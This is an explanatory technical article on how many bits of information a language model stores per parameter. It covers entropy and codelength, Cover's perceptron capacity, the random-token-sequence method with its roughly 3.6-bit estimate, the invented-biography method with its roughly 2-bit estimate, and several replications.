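# Measuring how many bits of knowledge a language model stores per parameter

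## What it means to store a bit in a parameter

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It stores what it retains from training in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A model's storage capacity is the amount of information about its training data that its parameters can hold. Researchers usually express it in bits per parameter. Capacity affects how large a model has to be to hold a given body of facts, and how much of its training text, including private or copyrighted passages, it could retain. A model normally can't hold a verbatim copy of all its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. The training data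 is more than 200 times the size of the model, a ratio far beyond what lossless compression of ordinary text achieves.

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, such as words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks. Given any stretch of text, it assigns each token in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all the other tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in the training data.

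### Entropy and codelength

One bit is the information needed to identify which of two equally likely outcomes occurred, such as heads or tails on a fair coin. The tutorial *Information Theory* (2018) illustrates this with a road that repeatedly forks in two. Three forks lead to eight destinations, so identifying one of them takes log2 8 = 3 bits. In general, identifying one of m equally likely options takes log2 m bits. A token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 therefore carries 11 bits, since 2^11 = 2,048. The bits from independent draws add up, so 64 such tokens carry 704 bits.

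Entropy extends this to options that are not equally likely. It is the average of −log2 p over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because its tosses are easier to predict.

The codelength of a text is the number of bits needed to write it down using a model's predictions. It equals −log2 p, where p is the probability the model gives the text. Arithmetic coding, a compression technique, shows why. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the segment for the actual first token, divides that segment in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The final segment has width p. The encoder then writes down a binary fraction that falls inside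 this segment. Each further binary digit halves the region the fraction specifies, so this takes about −log2 p digits (at most two more). A receiver with the same model can recover the tokens by repeating the divisions. Morris and colleagues compute the codelength from the model's probabilities without producing the compressed file.

An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary of 2,048 tokens gives each token in a sequence of 64 random tokens a probability of 1/2,048, so the codelength is the full 704 bits. If training on the sequence raises the probability of each correct token to 1/2, the codelength falls to 64 bits, one per token. Someone who has the trained model needs only those 64 bits to write the sequence down, so the other 640 must come from the model. Training changed only the parameters, so in this sense they have stored 640 bits.

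The measure counts partial knowledge. If training raises each token's probability only to 1/64, the model will almost never produce the whole sequence on its own, but the codelength still drops from 11 bits per token to 6, so the weights store 320 bits about the sequence.

A drop in codelength is harder to interpret for ordinary text. Morris and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 to the power of 100?", followed by its 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic assigns the answer a high probability whether or not it saw that line in training. Similarly, a model that has learned English spelling and grammar needs fewer bits for any English sentence, including sentences written after its training. Random tokens avoid this problem because learning one random sequence doesn't help a model predict another.

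### Capacity and the numeric format

A model's capacity is the largest number of bits it stores across datasets of different sizes. The amount it stores about one dataset may be lower simply because the dataset is small. For example, a thousand of the 64-token sequences contain 704,000 bits, so a model with a billion parameters could store every one of them and score only 0.0007 bits per parameter. To measure capacity, an experimenter trains the same model from scratch on larger and larger datasets until the total stored stops growing. Dividing that maximum by the number of trained parameters gives bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives the example of a model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits, a ratio of 2.2.

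Morris and colleagues treat capacity as a property of the learning algorithm, meaning the network together with the procedure that trains it. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains nearly all neural networks, is not guaranteed to find the best weights, so every measured capacity is a lower bound on what the same network could hold under a better training procedure.

The number format of the weights limits how much a model can store. A 16-bit weight can take at most 65,536 (2^16) different values, so a model with P such weights has at most 2^(16P) possible states. If there were more possible datasets than states, at least two datasets would have to share a state, and nobody could tell from the weights which of them the model had seen. A model can therefore store at most 16 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights, and at most 8 with 8-bit weights.

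The counting argument requires data drawn at random after the model's design is settled. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that it fails for a single dataset fixed in advance, because a programmer could write the data into the architecture and reproduce it with no trainable parameters. The argument also gives no reason to expect that training comes near the upper bound. Many different settings of the weights compute almost the same function, and the differences between them store nothing that a user could retrieve.

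### Two bits per weight in the perceptron

Storage is limited by more than the format of the weights. Even with weights of unlimited precision, a perceptron, the simplest neural network, can hold only a finite amount of information. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs one of two labels depending on the sign of the sum. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a technical report that preceded his 1965 journal article, Cover (1964) worked out how many arbitrarily labeled patterns a perceptron can sort into two classes.

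A pattern here is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. N points allow 2 to the power of N different labelings. The weights define a flat surface through the origin, and the perceptron can reproduce a labeling only if some such surface has all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other class on the other. Provided that no d of the points are linearly dependent, the number of labelings within reach is

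C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

By the formula, a device with two weights can produce all 4 labelings of two patterns, 6 of the 8 labelings of three, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four. When N = 2d, it can produce exactly half of the labelings. The transition around that point becomes abrupt as d grows, so that the device can almost certainly produce a random labeling of slightly fewer than 2d patterns and almost certainly cannot produce one of slightly more. Cover therefore proposed two patterns per weight as the device's natural capacity, which agreed with Koford's conjecture from experiments. Each random label carries one bit, so this capacity is 2 bits per weight.

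The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same number in 1988 using methods from statistical physics (Stojnic, 2013, *Another look at the Gardner problem*). She asked what fraction of all possible weight settings reproduces a given set of random patterns. Each additional pattern rules out some settings, and capacity is the number of patterns at which none remain. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) gives her result as 2N patterns for a unit with N inputs and real-valued weights, in the limit of large N.

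The perceptron's 2 bits per weight count only the labels it stores, not the patterns. Friedland, Metere and Krell (2018), in *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks*, follow the physicist David MacKay in treating the perceptron as a message. The sender trains it on points with random labels and transmits the weights. The receiver already has the points and uses the weights to restore the labels. The patterns, with d coordinates each, may contain far more information than the labels, and recalling a label requires presenting its pattern again. By contrast, the codelength used to measure a language model includes every token of the text, from the first one on. Friedland and colleagues also distinguish Cover's figure, which requires only half of the possible labelings to work, from a stricter one that requires all of them to work. Under the stricter requirement, the perceptron stores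 only one pattern per weight, or 1 bit.

### Recurrent networks

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, took the perceptron task over to recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and carry an internal state forward from each step to the next. They restate the older result for a layer with N inputs, N outputs and N² weights: 2N input patterns with N output bits each make 2N² bits, hence 2 per weight. (They describe the outputs as arbitrary, which is a little too strong, since on Cover's count half the labelings of each output are out of reach at exactly 2N.)

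Their own experiment used random strings of zeros and ones as inputs, each with one random binary label, which the network had to output some steps later. If the network gets a fraction p of b labels right, it has stored

b × [1 + p log2 p + (1−p) log2 (1−p)] bits.

For 1,000 labels, this comes to 1,000 bits when all are right, 531 bits when 90% are right, and zero when half are right, as expected from guessing. As in the codelength example, we subtract the uncertainty that remains given the network's outputs from the initial uncertainty about the labels. An automatic search chose the number of patterns and the training settings to maximize the stored total, typically over hundreds to thousands of training runs for each combination of architecture, depth and size.

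Collins and colleagues found that networks stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, about 5 on average, for all the architectures they tried and over several orders of magnitude in size. Perhaps the more useful finding was that the total grew in proportion to the number of parameters. They note that earlier successes in shrinking networks, by removing parameters or storing them with fewer bits, could have suggested that some designs use their parameters much more efficiently than others. The 5 bits are information about labels, though, and the networks were tuned far more heavily than most.

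### Why test scores do not give a figure

Unlike the work above, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested facts about the world in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, using T5, a family of Google language models. They trained the models further to answer trivia questions without consulting any documents, so the answers had to come from the parameters. On the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the score rose with each increase in model size, from 29.1 at 220 million parameters to 35.9, 43.4 and finally 50.1 at 11 billion.

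Larger models answer more questions. A fiftyfold increase in parameters did not even double the score, but that doesn't show that storage per parameter had collapsed. Allen-Zhu and Li make the same point about two later models from Meta. LLaMA-70B scores 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and LLaMA-7B scores 48.9%, but this ratio of 1.3 is no evidence that ten times the parameters hold only 30% more knowledge. Each correct answer earns one point, however much information it carries. An answer with two equally likely possibilities carries one bit, while a random nine-digit passport number carries about 30. The test also covers a tiny part of what a model may have stored, and when the training text comes from the web, nobody knows which facts appeared in it, or how often.

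Scores also depend on things other than storage. When Roberts and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter model further to fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, its TriviaQA score rose from 50.1 to 60.5 with no additional parameters. We can't tell from the score whether the model stored more facts or became better at producing those it already had. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that another model, BART, had trouble retaining details and further trouble answering questions about the details it had retained.

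Automatic marking can also understate what a model knows. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers to another question set, Natural Questions, that had been automatically marked wrong. Only 93 were wrong. Another 20 were correct but worded differently from the answer key, 20 were correct but missing from the key, and 17 belonged to questions with no definite answer out of context. Allowing for this raised the score to 57.8, while automatic marking had put their best models in the mid-thirties.

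Two more recent methods avoid these problems by training models on artificial data whose information content the experimenter knows in advance. Morris and colleagues use the random-sequence method, training models on tokens drawn uniformly at random, and find a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li use the synthetic-fact method, training models on biographies of invented people, and find about 2 bits per parameter.

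## Measuring capacity with random token sequences

Morris and colleagues introduced the random-sequence method in 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the slightly changed title *How much can language models memorize?* The abstract of that version still gives an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models built like OpenAI's GPT series.

### The procedure

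The experimenter draws N sequences of 64 tokens, picking every token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence carries 704 bits, so the dataset carries 704N. A model with random starting weights then trains on these sequences and on nothing else. Afterwards the experimenter computes the codelength of every training sequence under the model and subtracts the sum from the original total:

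bits stored = 704N − (L1 + L2 + … + LN),

where L1 is the codelength of the first sequence, L2 that of the second, and so on. Further runs with larger and larger N give the model's capacity, and a line fitted to the capacities of models of different sizes gives the bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues used the architecture of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, a network that turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, where each position can use information from the tokens before it. They estimated capacity from models with 1 to 8 layers and lists of 32 to 512 numbers (the model's width), giving them about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The larger models mentioned in the abstract, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, were used for experiments on membership inference, the task of deciding whether a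 given text was in the training data.

Small models were probably the only practical choice because each one had to train for so long. A run lasted a million steps with a batch of 2,048 sequences per step, so the model trained on about 2 billion sequences, counting repeats. With a dataset of 10,000 sequences, it trained on each one about 200,000 times. Morris and colleagues ran every combination of model and dataset size with five random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sequences.

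### Why random data rule out generalization

The tokens are independent and uniform, so the training sequences carry no information about any other sequence. No predictor can therefore average a loss below 704 bits per sequence on sequences outside the training set.

A model could still save bits by luck, but not many. Its probabilities for all 2^704 possible sequences add up to 1. To save k bits on a sequence, it must give that sequence 2^k times an equal share of the total, which it can do for at most one sequence in 2^k. The chance that a random sequence is one of them is therefore at most 2^−k, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million. The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset, so when a model saves millions of bits on its training sequences, the information must have entered the weights during training.

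*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the measurement and also tested this point by scoring the trained models on 1,024 random sequences from outside the training set. The apparent savings stayed below 0.25 bits per sequence in every run on the small model, compared with hundreds of bits per training sequence.

A finite random sample contains accidental patterns. As Liu points out in *Memory 1*, a blog post on storage in very simple networks, a fair coin may come up heads 52 times in 100 tosses, and a model that has learned to favor heads then predicts those tosses slightly better. The model has stored a fact about the sample rather than generalized, since the next 100 tosses needn't lean the same way. The codelength correctly counts this fact as about a tenth of a bit. In the token data, some tokens likewise appear slightly more often than one time in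 2,048. Learning the actual frequencies would save only about 1,500 bits over the whole dataset, however large it is, while the capacities being measured range from hundreds of thousands of bits to tens of millions.

### The plateau

As N grows, the stored total at first rises with the information in the data, because the model memorizes every sequence. Morris and colleagues found that the total then levels off at a value that depends on the model and hardly at all on the dataset.

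Take their model with 8 layers and a width of 256, which has 6.86 million parameters. Its capacity in half precision (16-bit training) was 2.51 × 10^7 bits, or 3.66 per parameter. Dividing by 704 shows that it has room for about 35,700 complete sequences. If the total rose in a straight line to that point and then stayed perfectly flat, the readings would be as follows:

| Sequences | Bits in the data | Bits stored | Stored per sequence | Stored per parameter |
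|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 million | 0.7 million | 704 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 million | 7.0 million | 704 | 1.03 |
| 35,700 | 25.1 million | 25.1 million | 704 | 3.66 |
| 100,000 | 70.4 million | 25.1 million | 251 | 3.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 704 million | 25.1 million | 25 | 3.66 |

In the first two rows, the model stores the whole dataset and has capacity left over. In the last two, the dataset exceeds the model's capacity, so the total stays at 25.1 million bits as the number of sequences grows. This total doesn't show how the bits are distributed among the sequences. With 100,000 sequences, the model might store a third of them perfectly, or it might store a little of each. If it spread its storage evenly over a million sequences, it would store only 25 of the 704 bits in each and could reproduce none of them, even though the total would be unchanged.

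At 3.66 bits per parameter, the model needs three parameters to store one 11-bit token. The full 25.1 million bits would fit in a 3.1-megabyte file, while the weights take up 13.7 megabytes at 16 bits each.

Two figures in the June 2025 text don't fit the rest of the data. One is the capacity of this same model, given as "23.9 MB", where the unit is evidently wrong. In megabytes, that would be 200 million bits, or 29 per parameter, but a 16-bit weight can hold at most 16. In megabits of 2^20 bits each, it is 2.51 × 10^7 bits, which matches the value in the paper's table.

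The other is a statement that a model with 8 million parameters stored between 3.56 and 3.65 × 10^6 bits on datasets ranging from 16,000 sequences into the millions. That would be less than half a bit per parameter, and a model of that size should have memorized all 16,000 sequences, which carry only 11.3 million bits. The range fits a model with about 1 million parameters, such as the one with 4 layers and a width of 128, whose capacity is listed in the table as 3.75 × 10^6 bits. Apart from the model's size, the observation is good evidence for the plateau, because the stored total stayed within a 3% range while the amount of data grew about a hundredfold.

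### From plateaus to 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues tabulate capacities for sixteen combinations of depth and width, with between 80,000 and 6.86 million parameters. In half precision, the readings in bits per parameter were:

| Layers | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
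| 8 | 2.86 | 3.19 | 3.49 | 3.66 |

The mean capacity is 3.51 bits per parameter, and training in 32-bit precision raised it to 3.83. The two lowest measurements come from models with extreme shapes, one with a single wide layer and the other with eight very narrow layers. The others all lie between 3.19 and 3.94, although the largest model has 85 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The smallest model also shows that some of the information is stored outside the layers, in the embedding table, which gives each of the 2,048 tokens its list of 32 numbers. The table accounts for 65,536 of the model's 80,400 parameters. The model stored about 316,000 bits. If they were all in the remaining 15,000 parameters, each would have to hold 21 bits, again more than a 16-bit weight allows.

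The headline figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from a line that Morris and colleagues fitted to capacity against parameter count, which has a slope of 3.64. The slope differs from the mean of 3.51 because the mean counts each of the sixteen models equally, while a least-squares fit minimizes squared errors in bits, which gives larger models more weight. A 1% error is 251,000 bits for the largest model and about 3,200 for the smallest. Once squared, the first error counts more than 6,000 times as much as the second, so the small models barely affect the slope.

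Fitting such a line to the sixteen tabulated capacities gives a slope of 3.63, close to the published value. Without the 6.86-million-parameter model, the slope drops to 3.51, so the data justify no more precision than "about 3.6". Even that may be too precise for a particular model, because the individual readings have a standard deviation of about 0.3 and the two models with extreme shapes fall about 20% short of what the slope predicts.

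All these values are lower bounds. Their regularity suggests that gradient descent falls short of the best weights by a similar margin at each model size, but it doesn't show how wide that margin is.

### Changing the length and the vocabulary

Morris and colleagues tested whether their arbitrary choices of 64-token sequences and a 2,048-token vocabulary affected the result. Using the model with 2 layers and a width of 128, they kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied the length from 4 to 256 tokens. In a second series, they kept the length at 64 and varied the vocabulary from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They predicted that the model would store all the information in the data or fill its capacity, whichever was smaller. They computed capacity from the parameter count, including the larger embedding table that a larger vocabulary needs. They report average errors of 1.7% for length and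 1.8% for vocabulary, but the individual errors for vocabulary average 1.5%.

The check is somewhat weaker than these percentages suggest. With 4 to 32 tokens per sequence, the dataset contains at most 1.44 million bits, and a model of this size has room for well over 2 million. In the run with the largest vocabulary, the dataset contains 3.15 million bits and the model has room for about 3.3 million. So five of the twelve runs show that a model memorizes a dataset that fits, but not where the limit is.

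The other seven do test the limit. In them, the model stored between 3.43 and 3.64 bits per parameter, which is good agreement across lengths from 64 to 256 tokens and vocabularies from 128 to 2,048. However, the published predictions correspond to 3.54 bits per parameter, not the 3.64 stated in the text. If they had used 3.64, the largest of the seven errors would be about 6%.

Two of the seven runs use the standard settings of 64 tokens and 2,048 vocabulary entries. They stored 2.29 and 2.39 million bits, compared with the capacity of 2.60 million that the main experiment found for the same model. The main experiment took the maximum over many dataset sizes, while these runs each used 4,096 sequences, which contain only slightly more information than the model can hold. The stored total apparently levels off gradually as a model fills up, so a single dataset of about that size can underestimate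 capacity by about 10%.

### When the dataset is too large

Another problem with much larger datasets is that the model passes through them fewer times in the same number of training steps. Each step handles 2,048 sequences, so a million steps amount to 128,000 passes through 16,000 sequences but only about 250 through 8 million. When Morris and colleagues trained a model of presumably 1 million parameters on their two largest datasets, of 4 and 8 million sequences, it ended at 2.95 and 1.98 million bits, compared with about 3.6 million on smaller datasets. They expect that both totals would have continued to rise toward the capacity with further training. Using only the largest dataset would have given an estimate little more than half the model's actual capacity.

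This is why the method takes the maximum over dataset sizes rather than the value at the largest N. The plateau isn't always flat even in a much simpler system. Liu trained a single layer of weights to assign one of 40 random labels to each of N random inputs and counted how many it got right. The count rose with N and then leveled off, as in the language models. But when the inputs had only 10 numbers each, it kept rising slowly, and when they had 40, it fell below its earlier peak. Liu traces both effects to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments training makes at each step, which was the same for layers of every size and so was too small for some and too large for others. He also found that the error surface, which training descends, becomes much more sharply curved near capacity, so fitting one more sample into a nearly full layer takes smaller steps.

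The measured capacity can drop to zero, as Tan and colleagues found with LoRA adapters, small sets of new parameters that they trained on top of a frozen model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, one adapter stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences, 93% in 1,600, 54% in 3,200, and none in 6,400. The frozen model's predictions followed the statistics of ordinary text, so before training it needed an average of 1,068 bits for a random sequence, far more than 704. Training on the largest set reduced this to about 840 bits for unseen sequences, so the adapter had learned something about random tokens in general. The measurement was still zero because the method counts only savings below 704 bits, and no training sequence went below that.

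### The replication by Tan, Du and Feng

Tan and colleagues mainly studied adapters. For comparison, they also measured the capacity of a small GPT-style model with 2.2 million parameters under full fine-tuning, where training can change all the weights. They used the same kind of data, sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and again took the largest total across dataset sizes as the capacity.

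The rest of the set-up differed in several ways. Their model didn't start from random weights, because they had already trained it on Wikipedia articles. As a result, it initially needed an average of 1,165 bits for a random sequence and had to shed 461 of them before any storage registered. They used batches of 512 sequences, a quarter of the size in the original experiment, and kept the weights in 32-bit precision. They also took readings at several points to see how far the result depended on the length of training:

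| Training steps | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3.04 |
| 64,000 | 3.62 |
| 256,000 | 3.95 |

The values are means over three seeds, and the last has a standard deviation of 0.16. Within the spread between seeds, this last value agrees with the mean of 3.83 that Morris and colleagues obtained in 32-bit precision, which is the proper comparison. The value at 64,000 steps is close to the half-precision slope of 3.64 only by coincidence, since the model had not yet reached capacity.

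It hadn't quite finished at 256,000 steps either. For full fine-tuning and the better adapters, the last doubling of training time still added 2 to 4%. Even so, the runs reached the original figure with about 130 million sequence presentations, a sixteenth of the number in the original experiment.

The replication covers one architecture at one size, so it can't confirm that capacity grows linearly with parameter count. It does show that the figure isn't specific to one group's code or to training from random weights. If the Wikipedia training had permanently used up some of the model's capacity, the measured capacity should have been lower.

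### Other experiments with random data

Several experiments use random data differently and get lower figures. They give the network a random input and count only the information in the answer, as with the perceptron.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer with 2 layers and a width of 128 that learned a random table. Each input was a pair of integers from 1 to 512, and each answer was another integer from the same range, which carries 9 bits. The network memorized 80% of the examples and stored 2.9 bits per parameter. In *Memory 2*, Liu (2026) found about 2.4 bits per parameter in a network with two layers of weights, and capacity again grew in proportion to size. He lists the reason for the 2.4 figure as an open question.

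The lowest figure comes from Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a study of grokking, in which a model starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. To measure the capacity of their transformers, they adapted the method of Morris and colleagues. Each example consisted of four random tokens and a random label, worth 6.8 bits, from a vocabulary of 115. They trained models of six widths, with roughly 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, on eight dataset sizes from 1,000 to 9,300 examples, and took the most bits memorized at each width as the capacity. Capacity increased almost perfectly linearly with parameter count, with a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter.

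With models this small, the slope also depends on how the line is fitted. The line with a slope of 0.785 has an intercept of 625 bits, about an eighth of what the smallest model stored. A line forced through zero has a slope of 0.830.

The fit explains only a small part of the gap to 3.6. The training settings are a more likely cause, because Song and Ye used two common techniques that work against memorization. Dropout switches off a random part of the network's internal signals at each step, so that the network can't rely on any single one. Song and Ye applied it to a fifth of the signals in one part of every layer. Weight decay continually pulls the weights toward zero, and they set it high. Tan and colleagues trained without weight decay and used no dropout in their adapters.

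Song and Ye's scoring was also stricter. In their sum, a confident wrong prediction cancels bits stored elsewhere, whereas Tan and colleagues count a sequence as zero if its codelength is above 704 bits. The two studies also differ in model size and in what they count as stored, so these results don't show how much each factor contributes. To find out, one would have to retrain Song and Ye's transformers without dropout and weight decay.

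## Measuring capacity with invented facts

The synthetic-fact method uses ordinary English sentences about invented people, which are much closer to the text that language models normally learn from than random token sequences are. Allen-Zhu and Li described it in a full paper in April 2024. Their version for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, is an extended abstract that leaves nearly all the experiments to the full paper.

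### The invented people

A fact in this method is a triple of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, October 2, 1996). The experimenter invents N people and picks each person's details at random from fixed lists, with equal probability for every entry:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
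| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

Everyone also has a city of work, but it adds no information because the employer's headquarters determines it. Each person has a unique full name from a pool of 160 million combinations.

A program then writes a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing from about 50 sentence templates for each attribute. One biography opens with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". Another might start with her university and end with her birthday. In the main dataset, the program chooses the templates and their order again each time a person appears, so the same facts recur in training but almost never in an identical biography. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore count exposures, the appearances of a fact in any wording, instead of passes over a fixed text. Their base results use 1,000 exposures per person.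 With 100, the models store about half as much.

The models start from random weights and train only on these biographies. They use the GPT-2 architecture, but with a newer method of encoding token positions and no dropout.

Allen-Zhu and Li also exclude from their parameter count the embedding-table rows for tokens that don't appear in the biographies, which use only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. This gives GPT-2 small 88 million parameters instead of the usual 124 million. A model of that size that stores 2 bits per parameter by their count would store only 1.4 by the usual count.

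### What counts as stored

Most of the words in a biography carry no facts about the person. A model can predict the rest of "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" by learning a template, so a low average loss over the whole text is weak evidence of how many people's facts it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore use only the loss on the tokens that make up names and values, and they sum these losses rather than averaging them. The sum is the codelength of the name or value, whether the tokenizer splits "Meta Platforms" into two tokens or five.

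Written in bits, the formula for the biography data is

bits per parameter = N × [(log2 N0 − Lname) + (log2 S0 − Lvalue)] / P.

P is the number of parameters and N is the number of people. N0 is the number of possible names, 160 million. S0 is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and its logarithm is the 47.6 bits in the table. Lname is the average codelength of a person's name under the trained model, and Lvalue is the average codelength of all the person's values once the name is known. As in the random-sequence method, each bracket is the number of bits needed without the model minus the number still needed with it. Allen-Zhu and Li call the result the capacity ratio. It describes one model on one dataset, so capacity in the sense used so far is the highest ratio they find.

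A model that knows every attribute of every person has an Lvalue of zero. Lname can't fall to zero, because nothing at the start of a biography shows which person it will be about. The best a model can do is give each of the N people an equal chance, which costs log2 N bits. A perfectly learned name therefore contributes log2 N0 − log2 N, or log2 (N0/N). (A full count of the possible sets of names comes out about 1.4 bits higher per person, which the formula ignores.)

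With a million people, there are 160 possible names for every real one, so a name adds log2 160 = 7.3 bits to the 47.6 bits of attributes. That makes 54.9 bits per person and about 55 million bits in all. The experiments described below suggest allowing one parameter for every 1.8 bits, which gives a model of about 30 million parameters. The same calculation for other population sizes gives:

| People | Bits per name | Bits per person | Total bits | Parameters at 1.8 bits each |
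|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.0 | 61.6 | 0.62 million | 0.34 million |
| 100,000 | 10.6 | 58.2 | 5.8 million | 3.2 million |
| 1 million | 7.3 | 54.9 | 55 million | 30.5 million |
| 10 million | 4.0 | 51.6 | 516 million | 287 million |

Partial knowledge also counts. A later paper in the Allen-Zhu and Li series mentions a model that recalls the year of birth but not the full date, which counts for part of the 16 bits.

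### Why the weights must hold that much

A theorem supports the formula. It gives a lower bound on how many different states a model's weights must be able to take to store random facts as well as the trained model does.

Suppose a model has learned a single fact, a random code with 1,024 possible values, and gives the right value half the time. A guesser who has seen neither the code nor the trained model sets the weights at random to one of their S possible states and queries the network for the code. With probability 1/S, this is the state that training would have produced, and then the answer is right half the time, so the guesser succeeds with probability at least 1/(2S). But a blind guess at a random code succeeds with probability at most 1/1,024, so S must be at least 512. The weights therefore hold at least 9 bits, which is the 10 bits of the code minus the 1-bit codelength of an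 answer given with probability 1/2.

Allen-Zhu and Li extend this reasoning to a whole dataset. This takes some work because all the names are different, the values belong to particular names, and the model may know each of them only partly. Their minimum, without small terms, is the top line of the formula.

Only the step that limits blind guessing requires random data, because a guesser who already knew the code could be right every time.

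The theorem shows how many bits the weights must contain to explain what a model knows, but not how many bits training can get into them.

### The 2-bit result

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with about 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. The best ratio was always at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with a single layer did slightly worse.

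A single lucky model could set the peak, so the researchers also compared each model with the demand of its dataset, which is the total bits in the data divided by the number of parameters. Models learned the facts almost perfectly wherever the demand was at most 1.8, the figure used in the worked example. This figure is probably more useful than the peak for choosing a model size, because a model at its peak of 2 or more may have been given more facts than it can store and get many of them wrong.

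The evidence for the upper limit covers a narrower range of model sizes than the experiments do. For datasets of 2 million people or more, Allen-Zhu and Li trained just one model size each, chosen so that the demand was about 2. They did this to limit computation, since the run with 10 million people took 64 A100 processors eight and a half days. Such a run can show that a large model reaches 2 bits per parameter, but not that it couldn't have held 3, because the data didn't contain that much. The evidence for an upper limit therefore comes from datasets of up to a million people, where only models with fewer than about 24 million parameters had a demand above 2.3.

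Other groups have adopted the method. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the same biographies and ratio to measure networks that run their layers several times.

### Fixed wording, rewritten biographies and abstract data

In one variant, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote a single biography for each person and repeated it word for word 1,000 times. The peak was again about 2 bits per parameter, though slightly lower. They attribute the difference to capacity used to memorize the sentences.

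The difference was surprisingly small. Specifying six templates, each chosen from 50, and one of 720 possible orders takes about 43 bits per person, nearly as many as the facts. A model can lower its loss by memorizing these choices when the wording is fixed, but not when it changes every time. If the models had stored the fixed wording as faithfully as the facts without storing more bits in total, the measured ratio should have dropped by almost half. So they either left much of the wording unlearned or stored more than 2 bits per parameter in total. The formula can't distinguish between these possibilities because it ignores the template tokens.

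A more realistic dataset contained 40 different biographies of each person, written by Meta's LLaMA2, for up to a million people. The text totaled 22 gigabytes, and 25 passes over it gave 1,000 exposures to each fact. The ratio was again near 2 bits per parameter. It fell slightly for larger models and more for small ones, presumably because LLaMA2 added irrelevant details, usually different ones each time. Still, storing facts written in forty versions clearly doesn't require a model forty times as large.

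The last variant drops realistic biographies. Each person has K attributes with names like "ID 7". Each attribute's value consists of C pieces, and each piece comes from a list of D random strings that are L tokens long. The experimenter can therefore vary the length of a value separately from its information content. With a list of 1,000 strings, one piece carries about 10 bits, whether the strings are one token long or fifty.

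The model also has to learn the list itself, and the formula for this dataset has a third term for it, K × D × log2 (T^L / D), where T is the number of different tokens. Take 100,000 people with 10 attributes, two pieces per value and 1,000 strings per list, each 10 tokens long and drawn from 1,000 tokens. The values then contain about 20 million bits, the names 1.1 million and the lists 0.9 million. Values usually dominate like this, but with few people and long strings the lists can matter as well. (The biography formula omits the corresponding term, as if the model had known the 300 university names from the start.)

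Allen-Zhu and Li tried up to 50 attributes per person, up to 50 pieces per value and strings of up to 50 tokens. The lists had 10 to 10,000 strings, and the number of different tokens ranged from 20 to 40,000. Peak capacity was at least 2 bits per parameter in every setting.

### A check with bare triples

An independent test with a different design gives nearly the same number. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) represented each fact as three tokens (a subject, a relation and an object) instead of a sentence, and the model had to predict the object from the other two. They chose each object at random from all n entities, so each fact carries log2 n bits. For each of 11 dataset sizes, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact, allowing up to 40,000 exposures and retuning the training settings.

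Counting all parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six larger datasets, which had 1,560 to 49,920 facts, and 0.72 to 1.80 for the five smaller ones. The ratio appears to level off as the datasets grow.

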